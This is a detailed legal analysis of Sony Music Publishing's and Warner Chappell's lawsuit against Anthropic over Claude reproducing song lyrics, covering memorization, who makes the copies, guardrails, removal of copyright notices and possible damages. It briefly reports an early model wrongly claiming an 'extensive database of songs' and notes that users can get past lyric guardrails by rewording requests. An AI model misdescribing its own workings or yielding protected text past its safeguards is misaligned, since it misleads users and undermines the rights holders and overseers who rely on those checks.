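A language model generates text by predicting the next word, not by looking up lyrics in a file. Usually many next words are plausible. But if the same passage appears many times in the training data, training makes one continuation far more likely than the rest, which researchers call memorization.

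A language model memorizes hit songs easily because many websites publish the same lyrics, and the chorus repeats within each copy. Given a title, the model predicts the first word, adds it to the text, and then predicts each following word the same way until the song ends. It is much less likely to reproduce in full an obscure song that appears on two or three pages.

Small differences in a model's accuracy on each word have a large effect on how often it reproduces a whole song perfectly. Suppose a lyric has 300 words and the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. It will make about three mistakes on average, and only about 5 percent of its attempts will be perfect. If the chance is 99.9 percent, about 74 percent of its attempts will be perfect. So a model can have memorized a song very well and still reproduce it with a few wrong words.

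Anthropic's staff knew about memorization. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote an unsealed *Bartz* filing in which employees said that Claude "reconstructs (copyrighted) training data with little prompting effort". They also quote a 2020 paper that Amodei and Mann helped write at OpenAI, on large models' capacity to memorize "vast amounts of content". That quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper was discussing the risk that models had seen their test questions during training.

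An accurate lyric in Claude's output is also good evidence that Anthropic trained the model on that song, because a model is very unlikely to produce 300 matching words by chance. The lyric doesn't show whether the words came from a website, a dataset or a songbook.

### Which answers can infringe

An answer infringes only if it copies expression that copyright protects. Courts set aside what nobody owns, such as titles, stock phrases, themes and an artist's style, and then ask whether the answer and the song are substantially similar. The complaint describes several kinds of answer, and under that test some are much more likely to infringe than others.

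| Kind of answer | Example in the complaint | Can it infringe? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim lyric | "Uptown Funk", given to an outside user | Yes |
| Nearly verbatim lyric | No named song | Yes, a few changed words make no difference |
| Rewritten lyric | A request to put Eminem's "Not Afraid" into Beyoncé's style | Often, as a derivative work, though a parody may be fair use |
| Mash-up | An employee's request for a poem made of fragments of 1960s and 1970s lyrics | Depends on how much it takes from each song |
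| Lyric "in the style of" an artist | No named song | Only if it repeats protected lines |
| New lyric that copies nothing | None needed | No |

Most of the arguments will be about the middle rows. OpenAI has already tried to get a claim dismissed by arguing that a group of authors hadn't shown that ChatGPT's output was substantially similar to their books, according to Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. The judge let the claim go ahead, even though ChatGPT had written summaries of the books and outlines for sequels, which needn't repeat many of an author's sentences. A claim over a rewritten lyric that keeps the original's story and images could survive in the same way.

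The outcome for mash-ups is harder to predict. A mash-up of two whole choruses takes a large and memorable part of each song, but one made of three-word phrases may take nothing that copyright protects. Judge Lee said in October that mash-ups might be fair use, which suggests she won't treat them all as copies.

The publishers also allege that Claude gives users lyrics they never asked for. A user who asks for a song's chords may get the words as well, and one who asks for a song on a general topic, naming no artist or title, may get lines from an existing song without knowing that anyone owns them. If the publishers can prove this, it is one of their more important allegations, because it is very hard to blame on the user. But the complaint doesn't name a song for which this happened.

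New lyrics that copy nothing matter only to the market harm argument under fair use.

### Whether the user makes the copy

Anthropic made its argument about users in *Concord I*, PayAuthors reports. The argument rests on a rule called the volitional conduct requirement. The rule dates from 1995, when a federal judge in California refused to hold Netcom, an internet provider, directly liable for posts that its computers had copied automatically for a subscriber. The usual comparison is to a shop that lets customers use a photocopier, where the customer makes the copy by choosing the page and pressing the button.

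The Ninth Circuit treats the volitional-conduct rule as a question of causation, asking whose conduct directly caused the copy. The word "volitional" is slightly misleading because the rule doesn't require the defendant to intend infringement.

Anthropic's best precedent is probably *Fox v. Dish Network*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2014. Dish supplied a recorder that could save every prime-time show on the four big networks, and decided when the recordings started and how long they lasted. The court still held that the customer who switched the feature on made the copies. Claude is automatic in the same way, since nobody at Anthropic picks a song when a user types a request.

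Sony and Warner can answer that a user who asks for "Redbone" supplies only the title. Anthropic collected the training text, built the model that produces every word of the lyric, and sells the service that delivers it. Dish's customers, by contrast, were recording broadcasts they already had the right to watch.

The publishers have a better test in a later case, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about photographs on the property site Zillow. The court said a website owner can be a direct infringer if it exercises control beyond the site's general operation, selects the material, or instigates the copying. The publishers' evidence about finetuning is relevant to instigation. They say Anthropic's contract workers repeatedly asked early models for lyrics, that the company gave those workers daily guidance over Slack, and that its records include a request for the first verse of "I Am the Walrus".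 In the exchange where the reviewer preferred the accurate version of "Hallelujah", the model's output also included a claim that it had "an extensive database of songs and their lyrics".

That last quotation proves little, because chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. The reviewer's choice is better evidence, but it has an innocent explanation. A reviewer choosing between a right answer and a wrong one will normally choose the right one, whatever the subject. Early in *Concord I*, Anthropic described lyric output as a bug rather than a feature. The finetuning records make that harder to believe, though they don't show that the company set out to build a lyrics service.

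The same records also help the publishers, because the people who asked for lyrics during finetuning and internal testing worked for Anthropic. Even on its own theory, the company made those copies and would have to defend them as fair use or as part of the training process.

For ordinary users, the strength of the defense should vary with the request:

- If a user pastes in a lyric and asks for a translation, the user supplied the words and Anthropic has a good argument.
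- If a user asks for a lyric by title, the case is close. The publishers seem slightly ahead, because Anthropic's model supplies the whole text.
- If Claude inserts someone's lyrics into a song about the weather, the user didn't choose to copy anything, and the defense looks very weak.

In a separate case, the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI in November 2025. The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics* reports that the court found that memorizing lyrics in a model is itself reproduction. According to Dataconomy, the court also rejected the argument that users are the ones liable for output. The judgment isn't final.

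### The abandoned claims over users' conduct

If users make the copies, a copyright owner would normally turn to secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement. Its two forms are contributory infringement, which Amodei and Mann are accused of over torrenting, and vicarious infringement, which covers a party that profits from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. Both require that someone else infringed directly. The Universal group pleaded both in *Concord I*, and Judge Lee ruled on them twice.

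On March 26, 2025, Judge Lee dismissed both claims but allowed the group to amend them. The group had described what unidentified users "can" do with Claude but hadn't clearly alleged that any of them had infringed, according to Complete Music Update (2025). At the hearing, the group seemed to accept that its own side had typed at least some of the prompts, Loeb & Loeb report. Lee didn't decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a third party, because the complaint referred only to "users" in general.

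It is still an open question whether a copy of lyrics infringes when the copyright owner's own agent asked Claude for it. An owner can't infringe its own copyright, so such a copy is arguably authorized. But owners have long used test purchases to catch people selling pirated goods, and courts often accept the results as evidence. The question doesn't arise when the examples come from users who aren't acting for the owner.

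The group rewrote its complaint, and the claims survived a motion to dismiss. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), dated October 6, Judge Lee relied on the group's allegations about Claude's guardrails. The group alleged that Anthropic adopted them after finding specific cases of infringement, improved them using real prompts and outputs, received a notice each time one was triggered, and studied cases in which they failed. If so, Anthropic knew about particular infringements. The company said this was "not true", but Judge Lee left that dispute for later.

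Anthropic objected to the vicarious claim by arguing that it had no direct financial interest in users' infringement. Judge Lee had rejected this argument in March and did so again. The group alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests lyrics and again when its paid API returns them, and that the lyrics help draw customers to Claude.

Neither ruling decided whether users or Anthropic make the copies. Anthropic hadn't asked the judge to dismiss the direct infringement claim, and the secondary claims were based on the assumption that users infringe.

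The October ruling is now of limited use to other publishers because it treated knowledge as enough for a contributory claim, and five months later the Supreme Court's *Cox* decision required intent. The Universal group then gave up both secondary claims. Concord Music Group (2026) told the court that the group had informed Anthropic of this on April 19 and asked it to agree to a permanent dismissal, but that Anthropic had declined. The next day Anthropic asked for judgment on the abandoned claims, presumably because a ruling in its favor would help it more in the later suits than a withdrawal would.

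The group also withdrew the matching vicarious claim from *Concord II*, but Judge Lee approved that dismissal without prejudice, according to AI Musicpreneur, a music business site. In principle, the group could refile the claim.

Sony and Warner filed after all this and pleaded only direct infringement for output. That was sensible after *Cox*, since Claude has many lawful uses and it would be difficult to prove that Anthropic wants its users to infringe. But their output claim now depends on showing that Anthropic itself makes the copies. If Judge Lee accepts the volitional conduct defense, they can only ask for permission to add a secondary claim, which their own lawyers have already dropped elsewhere.

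### Guardrails and the *Concord I* agreement

Anthropic says it has long used guardrails against reciting lyrics and later strengthened them. PayAuthors reports that the Universal group says in its summary judgment motion that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after the group sued. In its earlier complaint, however, the group alleged that Anthropic had guardrails before the suit and that they proved it knew about the infringement. Both accounts could be true if the early guardrails were limited or had some other purpose.

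The Universal group asked for a court order to stop Claude from giving out its lyrics during the case. The two sides settled that part of the dispute on December 30, 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the court approved the agreement in January 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails on its current models and products. It did not admit that earlier answers had infringed copyright, and it remained free to keep training on lyrics.

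Sony and Warner aren't parties to that agreement, so they can't enforce it. They may benefit from it anyway, because Anthropic has little reason to limit a lyrics filter to certain publishers' songs.

Guardrails are only a partial defense. They can't undo an answer Claude has already given, and direct infringement doesn't depend on what the defendant knew or how careful it was. They do help Anthropic argue that infringement is now rare, that it acted responsibly, and that it doesn't need a court order to make it stop. The October 2025 ruling also showed a drawback of guardrails. To run a good filter, a company has to study what gets through, and a plaintiff can then argue that the company knew about the infringement.

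The publishers reply that Anthropic knows users can get past the guardrails by rewording a request, and that it has neither fixed this nor removed the lyrics from its training data. Research has found that commercial models can return long passages of copyrighted text despite their safeguards, and the publishers cite a January 2026 paper on books as evidence that Claude can too.

The publishers allege in their complaint that Anthropic uses pirated LibGen books "in connection with its guardrails". This might mean that the system compares Claude's answers with the books to catch copied passages. Such a filter needs a copy of whatever it is meant to block, and Anthropic could make a respectable fair use argument for keeping one to prevent infringement. It would have more trouble justifying the use of a pirated copy.

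The parties to *Concord I* have disputed how well the guardrails work. In late 2025, they disagreed about what the Universal group had to disclose from its own investigation of lyrics that got past the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic spar over meaning of court's discovery ruling* (2025). The dispute involved a sample of 5 million prompts and outputs and a separate set of 15,000. Records on that scale could show how often real users receive lyrics, which is more useful to know than the results of tests by either side's experts.

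### Old answers and new models

Anthropic's October 13 motion in the BMG case challenges the output claim only for models released after October 2023. All six of BMG's examples came from a 2023 declaration by an investigator in *Concord I*. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argued that these examples couldn't support a claim about later models, particularly since BMG itself says those models have stronger guardrails.

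The argument is reasonable, though limited. Anthropic trains each model separately and can change the filters around it, so an answer from a 2023 model is weak evidence of how Claude behaves in 2026. Anyone can test the current models for the price of a subscription, so when a complaint filed in 2026 relies entirely on answers from 2023, there is reason to suspect that recent tests didn't support the plaintiff's case.

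But the objection doesn't apply to the older models, where Anthropic apparently accepts for now that six examples are enough for the publishers to proceed on a list of 493 songs. An infringement still counts if it is old, so the age of the examples matters more to whether the publishers can get an order controlling what Claude does in future.

The publishers could also point to their allegation that Anthropic trained every model on their lyrics. If a new model has memorized the same lyrics as earlier models and only a filter blocks them, some will reach users when the filter fails. That is a fair inference, but it isn't evidence of a particular infringing answer. The publishers' finetuning records have the same weakness as BMG's examples, because they come from work that Anthropic published in 2022, before it released Claude.

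The publishers quote categories of request from Anthropic's more recent usage data, including "[h]elp me find, analyze, or modify song lyrics" and "[t]ranslate songs or lyrics between languages". These categories show that people use Claude for lyrics, but not what Claude replied or whether the user had pasted in the words.

### What Judge Lee wanted in *Concord II*

In the August motion that led to the November 4 ruling, Anthropic said the *Concord II* complaint lacked "even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", as quoted by Music Business Worldwide. The Universal group had alleged only in general terms that Claude still reproduces its lyrics. The group had many examples in *Concord I*, but those were for a different list of songs.

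Judge Lee agreed that the complaint wasn't specific enough about output, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Anthropic had asked her to dismiss the claim permanently, but she let the group file a new complaint and set a schedule for it.

Her ruling is consistent with her rulings in *Concord I*, and she seems to want facts about what happened. The group lost in March 2025 because it described what users could do, and it won that October because it described what Anthropic had detected and recorded.

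She has also put the later music suits on hold, agreeing to the parties' proposal that nobody amend a complaint or file a further motion to dismiss until she has ruled on Anthropic's expected challenge to the new *Concord II* complaint. The Sony and Warner suit is almost certainly one of those on hold. Anthropic therefore does not need to challenge the publishers' output claim yet, and by the time it does, both sides should know much more precisely what she requires.

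### Whether six songs are enough

Sony and Warner would meet the least demanding version of that standard. They cite pages of the *Concord I* record that they say show Claude giving outside users the lyrics to their six songs. They add that the same filings contain lyrics to more than 100 works owned by others, which makes it harder to dismiss the six as anomalies.

However, the passage doesn't quote the users' requests or show Claude's answers alongside the original lyrics. It also omits the dates of the answers and the models that produced them. If the answers all date from 2023, Anthropic can repeat its argument from the BMG case and ask Judge Lee to confine the claim to early models.

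The six examples also cover very little of Exhibit B. Even if that list had only 20,000 songs, they would be 0.03 percent of it. The publishers can argue that they shouldn't need an example for every song, because only Anthropic has the records. The Universal group's tests, in which Claude allegedly returned all 499 songs it was asked for, give some support to the inference that Claude would reproduce the other listed songs too. That inference is good for famous songs but poor for obscure ones, which a model is less likely to have memorized, and a catalog of tens of thousands of songs will contain many obscure ones.

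Other courts haven't set a required number of examples. In a suit by news publishers against the AI company Cohere, a federal court relied partly on 75 examples when it let claims over users' infringement proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The judge was deciding whether Cohere knew or should have known about that infringement, which isn't an issue for a direct claim, so the case is only a rough guide to how much detail is persuasive.

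The output claim will most likely survive in part. The six songs should be enough to sustain a claim that Claude has reproduced lyrics verbatim. The allegations about mash-ups, imitations of an artist's style and unrequested lyrics are much more likely to be dismissed, because the publishers do not connect any of them to a named song of their own. On those points, their complaint is about as general as the one Judge Lee found inadequate.

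These gaps look fixable. The parties to *Concord I* refiled fuller public versions of their summary judgment papers on September 22, 2026, almost four weeks after Sony and Warner sued. The publishers' lawyers can now search those papers for dates, model names and more of their clients' songs, and add what they find once the hold on amendments ends.

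## The claim that Anthropic removed credits and copyright notices

Count IV is the publishers' only claim that isn't for copyright infringement. In it, they accuse Anthropic of removing copyright management information (CMI) from their lyrics, in violation of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The claim carries separate damages of up to $25,000 per violation.

Anthropic has asked Judge Lee to throw out the same kind of claim in *Concord I*, *Concord II* and the BMG case. The Ninth Circuit's September 2026 decision in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about AI-written computer code, probably defeats most of Sony and Warner's claim about credits missing from Claude's answers. But the court didn't decide whether an AI company breaks the law by removing credits from its training data.

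### Four things to prove

Section 1202(b)(1) of the Copyright Act prohibits removing or altering CMI, and section 1202(b)(3) prohibits distributing copies of a work after someone has removed it. Under either provision, Sony and Warner have to prove four things:

1. The lyric carried CMI, such as a title, a songwriter's name or a copyright notice.
2. Anthropic removed or altered it, or distributed copies of the lyric without it.
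3. Anthropic meant to remove the CMI, or knew when it distributed the copies that someone had removed it without permission.
4. Anthropic knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

Some courts call the last two requirements "double scienter" because both concern the defendant's state of mind. Plaintiffs often fail to prove the fourth. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit case, two photographers sued a company whose real estate software removed hidden data, including credits, from their pictures. They lost because they showed only a general possibility that the missing data would help someone infringe, which wasn't enough to prove that the company had reason to know it would.

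In *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, a 2020 case about a news photograph that ran with the wrong credit, a federal appeals court in New York held that a defendant can meet the fourth requirement by concealing its own infringement, not only someone else's. The ruling helps music publishers because they can argue that Anthropic was hiding its own copying and don't have to identify a user who infringed.

### What an extraction tool does to a lyric page

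Suppose a crawler saves a page from a licensed lyric site, and an engineer runs it through an extraction tool that keeps only the main text. The result might look like this:

| On the page | Is it CMI? | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Menu, advertisements, links to other songs | No | Gone |
| Song title, as a heading | Yes | Gone, or stored apart from the text |
| The lyric | No | Kept |
| "Written by Jane Doe", below the lyric | Yes | Kept or gone, depending on the layout |
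| "© 2019 Example Music", in the footer | Yes, if it refers to the song | Gone |

Extraction tools judge each block of a page by features such as its length, number of links, and how much it resembles ordinary prose. They generally don't look for copyright notices, so a footer usually fails those tests whether it contains a copyright notice or a telephone number.

Many footers also name the website's owner rather than the song's, and courts have sometimes refused to treat such a notice as CMI for everything on the page. The publishers have a stronger argument that titles and songwriter credits are CMI. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say they typically require licensed sites to show both with each lyric. The publishers would still have to show what Anthropic's tool did with the titles and credits.

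### The 2021 messages about jusText and Newspaper

The publishers' best evidence dates from Anthropic's first months. By their account, Mann, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other senior staff compared three extraction tools, Newspaper, Readability and jusText, in May 2021. In June, Mann and Kaplan rejected jusText because it left too much "useless junk" in the text. On one page, it had kept an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice from the footer. Newspaper reliably removed such names and notices, and the two men considered it "a significant improvement".

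The publishers say this proves that Anthropic chose Newspaper because it was better at removing copyright notices. They also say Anthropic wanted to hide its copying, because a model trained on lyrics with notices attached will tend to produce the notices too, and a user who sees one will realize that somebody owns the lyrics. The publishers add that Amodei, Mann and Kaplan had helped build training data with Newspaper at OpenAI, which they call a history of removing CMI.

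Anthropic may also have removed footers for the innocent reason that they are clutter. Phrases such as "All rights reserved" and "Privacy policy" appear on millions of pages, and a model that trains on them may reproduce them where they don't belong. All three tools exist to remove this kind of material, so Anthropic was only choosing how thoroughly to clean the pages. The history at OpenAI fits this explanation at least as well, because it suggests that Newspaper was a routine choice. The publishers also don't say that the "© 2019" page had lyrics on it.

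Both explanations assume that Anthropic didn't want Claude to repeat footers. The publishers don't have to prove a bad motive: if Anthropic meant to remove the notices and had reasonable grounds to know that this would conceal infringement, it could be liable even if its main aim was clean data. The messages are good evidence of intentional removal, since Mann and Kaplan apparently saw a copyright notice and preferred the tool that deleted it. They are much weaker evidence about concealment, which doesn't come up in any of the quoted fragments.

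It's also hard to see what the removal would hide. Outsiders can't read Anthropic's training files, so a footer missing from one doesn't mislead anybody. A user who asks for "Uptown Funk" already knows the title, and a publisher can recognize its own lyric without a notice. The publishers' theory makes more sense when Claude puts someone's lines into a song the user thinks is new. The publishers also argue that missing notices make copyrighted works harder to find in the training data, which could matter when lawyers search those files during a lawsuit.

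### How the claim survived in *Concord I*

Judge Lee dismissed the Universal group's CMI claim in March 2025 but allowed the group to try again. Its amended complaint, filed in April, included the allegations about jusText and Newspaper, and Anthropic again asked her to dismiss the claim.

This time Anthropic didn't dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that the group had adequately alleged intentional removal. It argued that the allegations showed at most a desire to remove CMI, "but not at all as to why". On October 6, 2025, Judge Lee rejected that argument in an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true:

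- some of Anthropic's founders knew that models memorize training text and repeat it;
- Anthropic knew that Claude would return lyrics with their CMI unless the company removed it first;
- the founders chose Newspaper over jusText because it removed more.

She concluded that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would conceal its own infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the group's theory, Anthropic chose Newspaper to keep Claude from giving users copyright management information along with the lyrics.

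Anthropic had relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which another judge in the same district dismissed a similar claim by book authors. Judge Lee thought that case was different because the authors had made only bare assertions, and because the judge was considering infringement by ChatGPT's users, whereas the Universal group accused Anthropic of hiding its own infringement. She thought *Kadrey v. Meta* was a better comparison. In that case, Judge Chhabria let a CMI claim go ahead because the authors suing Meta alleged that it knew its model was prone to repeating CMI and took steps to prevent this.

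The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* eventually lost that claim as well. In June 2025, after finding that Meta's training was fair use, Chhabria granted Meta judgment on the CMI claim because there was no infringement to conceal. Anthropic could make the same argument. If Judge Lee finds that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, the publishers will have to connect the missing credits to some other infringement, such as in Claude's output.

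Judge Lee also left open whether removing CMI conceals infringement by Claude's users. Sony and Warner allege this too, and it could matter if she accepts Anthropic's argument that users make the copies in Claude's answers. The users would then be the infringers, and the publishers could argue that the missing credits kept users from realizing they were infringing.

Anthropic's motion for summary judgment in *Concord I* also challenges this claim, PayAuthors reports. To keep the claim, the group needs evidence from which a jury could find concealment, a harder test than the one it passed at the pleading stage in 2025.

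### What the Ninth Circuit decided in *Doe v. GitHub*

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source software, which programmers publish for others to use. Many licenses on the site let anyone copy the code as long as they keep the author's name and copyright notice with it. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, two AI tools that write code, were trained on the public projects there.

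Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the companies' tools could return the programmers' code without the names, notices and license terms. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing code "essentially verbatim". The digital rights group EFF (2025) pointed out that the programmers didn't claim the tools' output infringed their copyrights. They relied on section 1202 and two contract claims.

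Much of the argument before the appeal was about how closely a copy must match the original. EFF said courts around the country had adopted an "identicality rule" on the theory that section 1202 applies when someone removes CMI from an existing work, not when a new work lacks it. The district judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the programmers' CMI claim, and they appealed before the rest of the case ended.

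The Ninth Circuit agreed with Tigar on September 16, 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel that Copilot and Codex don't remove CMI from a copy of an existing work "but instead create new works that never contained that information". Cutting the poet's name off a photocopied poem removes CMI. On Miller's reasoning, a person who writes the poem out from memory without naming the poet hasn't removed any, although the copy may still infringe the poet's copyright.

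The opinion doesn't protect AI companies in every case. In its article *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, quotes the court's rule that plaintiffs need "facts showing its removal or alteration". CCIA acknowledges that a close match between two works can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. But a match and a missing credit aren't enough by themselves.

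Six months earlier, Larissa Bersh (2026) had argued for a broader reading of section 1202 in *Beyond Infringement*, published in the *Stanford Law Review*. She wrote that anyone who copies a work must copy its CMI too, and that Congress meant to make internet users aware of a work's terms. Under that reading, Copilot would risk violating section 1202 whenever it returned someone's code without its license. EFF, which also filed a brief, took the narrower view, and Mullin (2026) welcomed the decision on its behalf in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the words "remove or alter" better, though it gives authors little protection against a machine that can repeat their work without opening the original file.

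### What the decision leaves open

On appeal, the programmers also argued an "input" theory, that the companies violated section 1202 by what they did with the code used for training. The panel refused to consider it because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers hadn't given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. A party that raises an argument too late usually forfeits it.

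The panel therefore didn't decide whether an AI company violates section 1202 by running web pages through a tool like Newspaper. The reasoning about new works doesn't answer that question either, because a saved web page is a copy of an existing work. If that copy contains a songwriter's name before extraction but not afterward, somebody has removed it.

Plaintiffs who sue over training data can have trouble showing that they were harmed. In November 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed a CMI claim against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they hadn't shown a concrete injury from the removal. The Ninth Circuit held that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it rejected their claim on other grounds. Sony and Warner should be able to meet the Ninth Circuit's test for injury, since they allege that Claude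 has already returned their lyrics to users.

### Anthropic's arguments in *Concord II* and the BMG case

Anthropic filed its *Concord II* motion six weeks before *Doe v. GitHub*. As PayAuthors summarizes the motion, Anthropic objected to the infringement claim because the Universal group had no example of infringing output. This objection also weakens the CMI claim, because a plaintiff with no example of a lyric in Claude's output has no example of a lyric missing its credits.

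By the time Anthropic moved to dismiss BMG's CMI claim in October, it could use *Doe v. GitHub* as its main authority. PayAuthors describes three arguments:

- Claude's answers are new works, so nobody removed anything from them.
- BMG hasn't plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed CMI from BMG's own songs during training.
- BMG hasn't plausibly alleged double scienter.

The argument about answers is strong because the Ninth Circuit's decision binds Judge Lee. The argument about BMG's own songs would be reasonable at trial, since a general account of how Anthropic cleans web pages doesn't show what happened to a particular lyric. But that is a lot to require in a complaint when only Anthropic has the files. Judge Lee found similar allegations of double scienter sufficient in 2025, so Anthropic will have to show that BMG alleged less or persuade her to change her mind.

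### The November ruling in *Concord II*

Judge Lee's November 4 decision in *Concord II* was more favorable to Anthropic than her 2025 order. She found the Universal group's allegations about output too general, but Law360's summary doesn't say whether she also dismissed the CMI claim.

If the judge dismissed the copyright management information (CMI) claim as far as it concerned Claude's output, the ruling would be easy to reconcile with her earlier order. In 2025, Anthropic didn't dispute, for the purposes of its motion, that Claude returned lyrics without CMI. By November 2026, she had *Doe v. GitHub* to follow, and the complaint before her gave no examples of output.

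Dismissing the part about training would be a bigger change. *Doe v. GitHub* doesn't cover it, and the jusText and Newspaper messages are as persuasive now as they were in 2025. The judge could have dismissed it if the new complaint described the removal less fully, or if she wanted facts connecting the removal to particular songs. Whatever she decided, the Universal group may file a better complaint, and her ruling on that version would probably be the most useful guide to Count IV.

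### Credits missing from the training data

Sony and Warner allege in Count IV that Anthropic removed copyright management information (CMI) in training, in Claude's output and while torrenting. The training theory is the strongest because their complaint repeats nearly all the allegations that persuaded Judge Lee in 2025, including those about Anthropic's choice of the Newspaper extraction tool and its founders' knowledge of memorization. It should survive a motion to dismiss unless she now expects evidence about individual songs.

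The publishers' best source for this claim is Common Crawl. They allege that Anthropic downloaded pages from Musixmatch and LyricFind that carried the required credits, and that Anthropic itself then extracted the text. The Pile is less useful to them because they say its creators had already used tools such as Newspaper and Dragnet on it, and Anthropic can't have removed notices that were gone before it downloaded the file. The publishers reply that Anthropic "distributed" the stripped lyrics by copying datasets like these, but saving a file on the company's own servers isn't normally distribution.

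The publishers also allege that Anthropic removes any remaining CMI when it converts text into tokens. This seems to misdescribe tokenization, which converts copyright notices and lyrics into numbers in the same way, without deleting either.

Even if the claim gets past a motion to dismiss, the publishers will find it harder to win. The messages are from 2021, and the publishers quote nothing comparable to support their allegation that Anthropic still uses the same methods. They would need records of how Anthropic processed text for the later Claude models. They would also have to link tens of thousands of songs to pages that carried CMI, though a sample of pages from each licensed site might cover many songs.

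### Credits missing from Claude's answers

The claim that Claude removes credits when it outputs lyrics probably won't survive in its simple form. Under *Doe v. GitHub*, a lyric that Claude returns without naming the songwriter is a new work that never carried the name. Sony and Warner could argue that a complete, word-for-word copy of a song isn't new in any ordinary sense, but the programmers in that case lost even though they also had nearly verbatim examples.

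The publishers have a better argument under section 1202(b)(3). If Anthropic stripped the credits before training and Claude gives users the same lyrics, the company may be distributing copies of works knowing that their copyright management information has been removed. Judge Lee relied on much the same connection in her October 2025 order. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to consider it, because the programmers had forfeited their theory about inputs.

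Anthropic can answer that the copy a user receives isn't the copy the extraction tool changed. That seems the stronger position after *Doe v. GitHub*, but it isn't clear enough to require Judge Lee to dismiss the theory without looking at the evidence.

The publishers also need more detailed facts. They describe answers in which Claude gave lyrics to six of their songs, but they don't say whether each answer left out the title or the songwriters. Claude may well repeat a title that the user has just typed.

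### Credits missing from torrented songbooks

The torrenting theory is the weakest, because BitTorrent doesn't remove anything from a book. A torrent includes a digital fingerprint for each piece of a file, and the downloading program rejects any piece that doesn't match. So a songbook shared with its copyright page still has that page after it is downloaded.

Sony and Warner's own allegations also weaken this theory. The publishers say that the torrented books contain the CMI for each song, that many of them print a warning against copying, and that Anthropic still has the files in their original formats. To sustain the theory, they would need evidence that the pirate libraries had stripped the credits from some books and that Anthropic knew this when it uploaded pieces of those books.

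Anthropic may have removed title pages and credits later, when it extracted text from the books to train a research model. Sony and Warner could pursue that removal under their training theory even if they lose this one.

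## What Anthropic could have to pay or change

Damages for missing credits would be added to the damages for copyright infringement. If Sony and Warner won on every claim and every song, and received the maximum award for each song, Anthropic could owe them billions of dollars. The real figure will almost certainly be much lower. The publishers also want court orders that would change how Anthropic builds and runs Claude.

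### How statutory damages work

A copyright owner who wins can recover its actual losses and the infringer's profits. At any time before final judgment, it can instead choose statutory damages, which fall within a range set by Congress. Axios notes that statutory damages don't require the owner to prove a financial loss. That helps music publishers, who would struggle to show how much money the owner of "September" lost because of Claude's training.

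Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, a law review article, adds that a judge can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think it was infringing. Anthropic raised innocent infringement in *Concord I*, but the Copyright Act generally rules out that reduction when the published copy carried a copyright notice. The notices that Anthropic allegedly deleted from lyric pages could therefore hurt it on this point too.

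An owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant infringed it. If Anthropic copied "Uptown Funk" from three websites, trained ten models on it and returned the lyrics to a thousand users, the publishers would still get a single award for that song. According to official notes in the U.S. Code, the number of awards doesn't increase with the number of owners. Suing Amodei and Mann doesn't create extra awards either, where they share liability with the company. But the rule covers the infringements in one "action", so co-owners who sue separately over a song such as "California Gurls" may each ask for an award.

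Songbooks could reduce the number of awards, because all the parts of a compilation count as one work. The Association of Research Libraries (2008) gives the example of a magazine with 100 photographs, which would bring at most $150,000 rather than $15 million. Under this rule, a pirated book of 50 songs would bring one award. Anthropic would have trouble using the rule in California, where the Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has independent economic value, and songs clearly do, since people license and perform them one at a time.

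Removing copyright management information (CMI) carries separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, according to the statute on GovInfo. The statute doesn't specify whether removing the same credit for five models counts as one violation or five, so the two sides would probably dispute the number.

### The sums for 10,000 songs

To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below use 10,000 songs, though the publishers say Exhibit B lists more. They also assume one CMI violation per song.

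| Award | Per song | 10,000 songs |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, minimum | $750 | $7.5 million |
| Copyright, ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $300 million |
| Copyright, willful maximum | $150,000 | $1.5 billion |
| CMI, minimum | $2,500 | $25 million |
| CMI, maximum | $25,000 | $250 million |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could owe at most $1.75 billion, or $3.5 billion for 20,000 songs. The Universal group's demand for more than $3 billion in *Concord II* comes from the same calculation, since 20,517 songs at $150,000 each is about $3.08 billion.

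At the low end of the damages range, the CMI claim is worth more than three times as much as the copyright claims, so Anthropic has good reason to keep contesting it, even though it is the smaller part of the headline figure.

### Why the headline figures are ceilings

The publishers have asked for a jury, so jurors would probably choose the amount. The Copyright Act contains little guidance for them beyond requiring that the sum be just. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) in *Bartz*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted Alsup's observation that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases.

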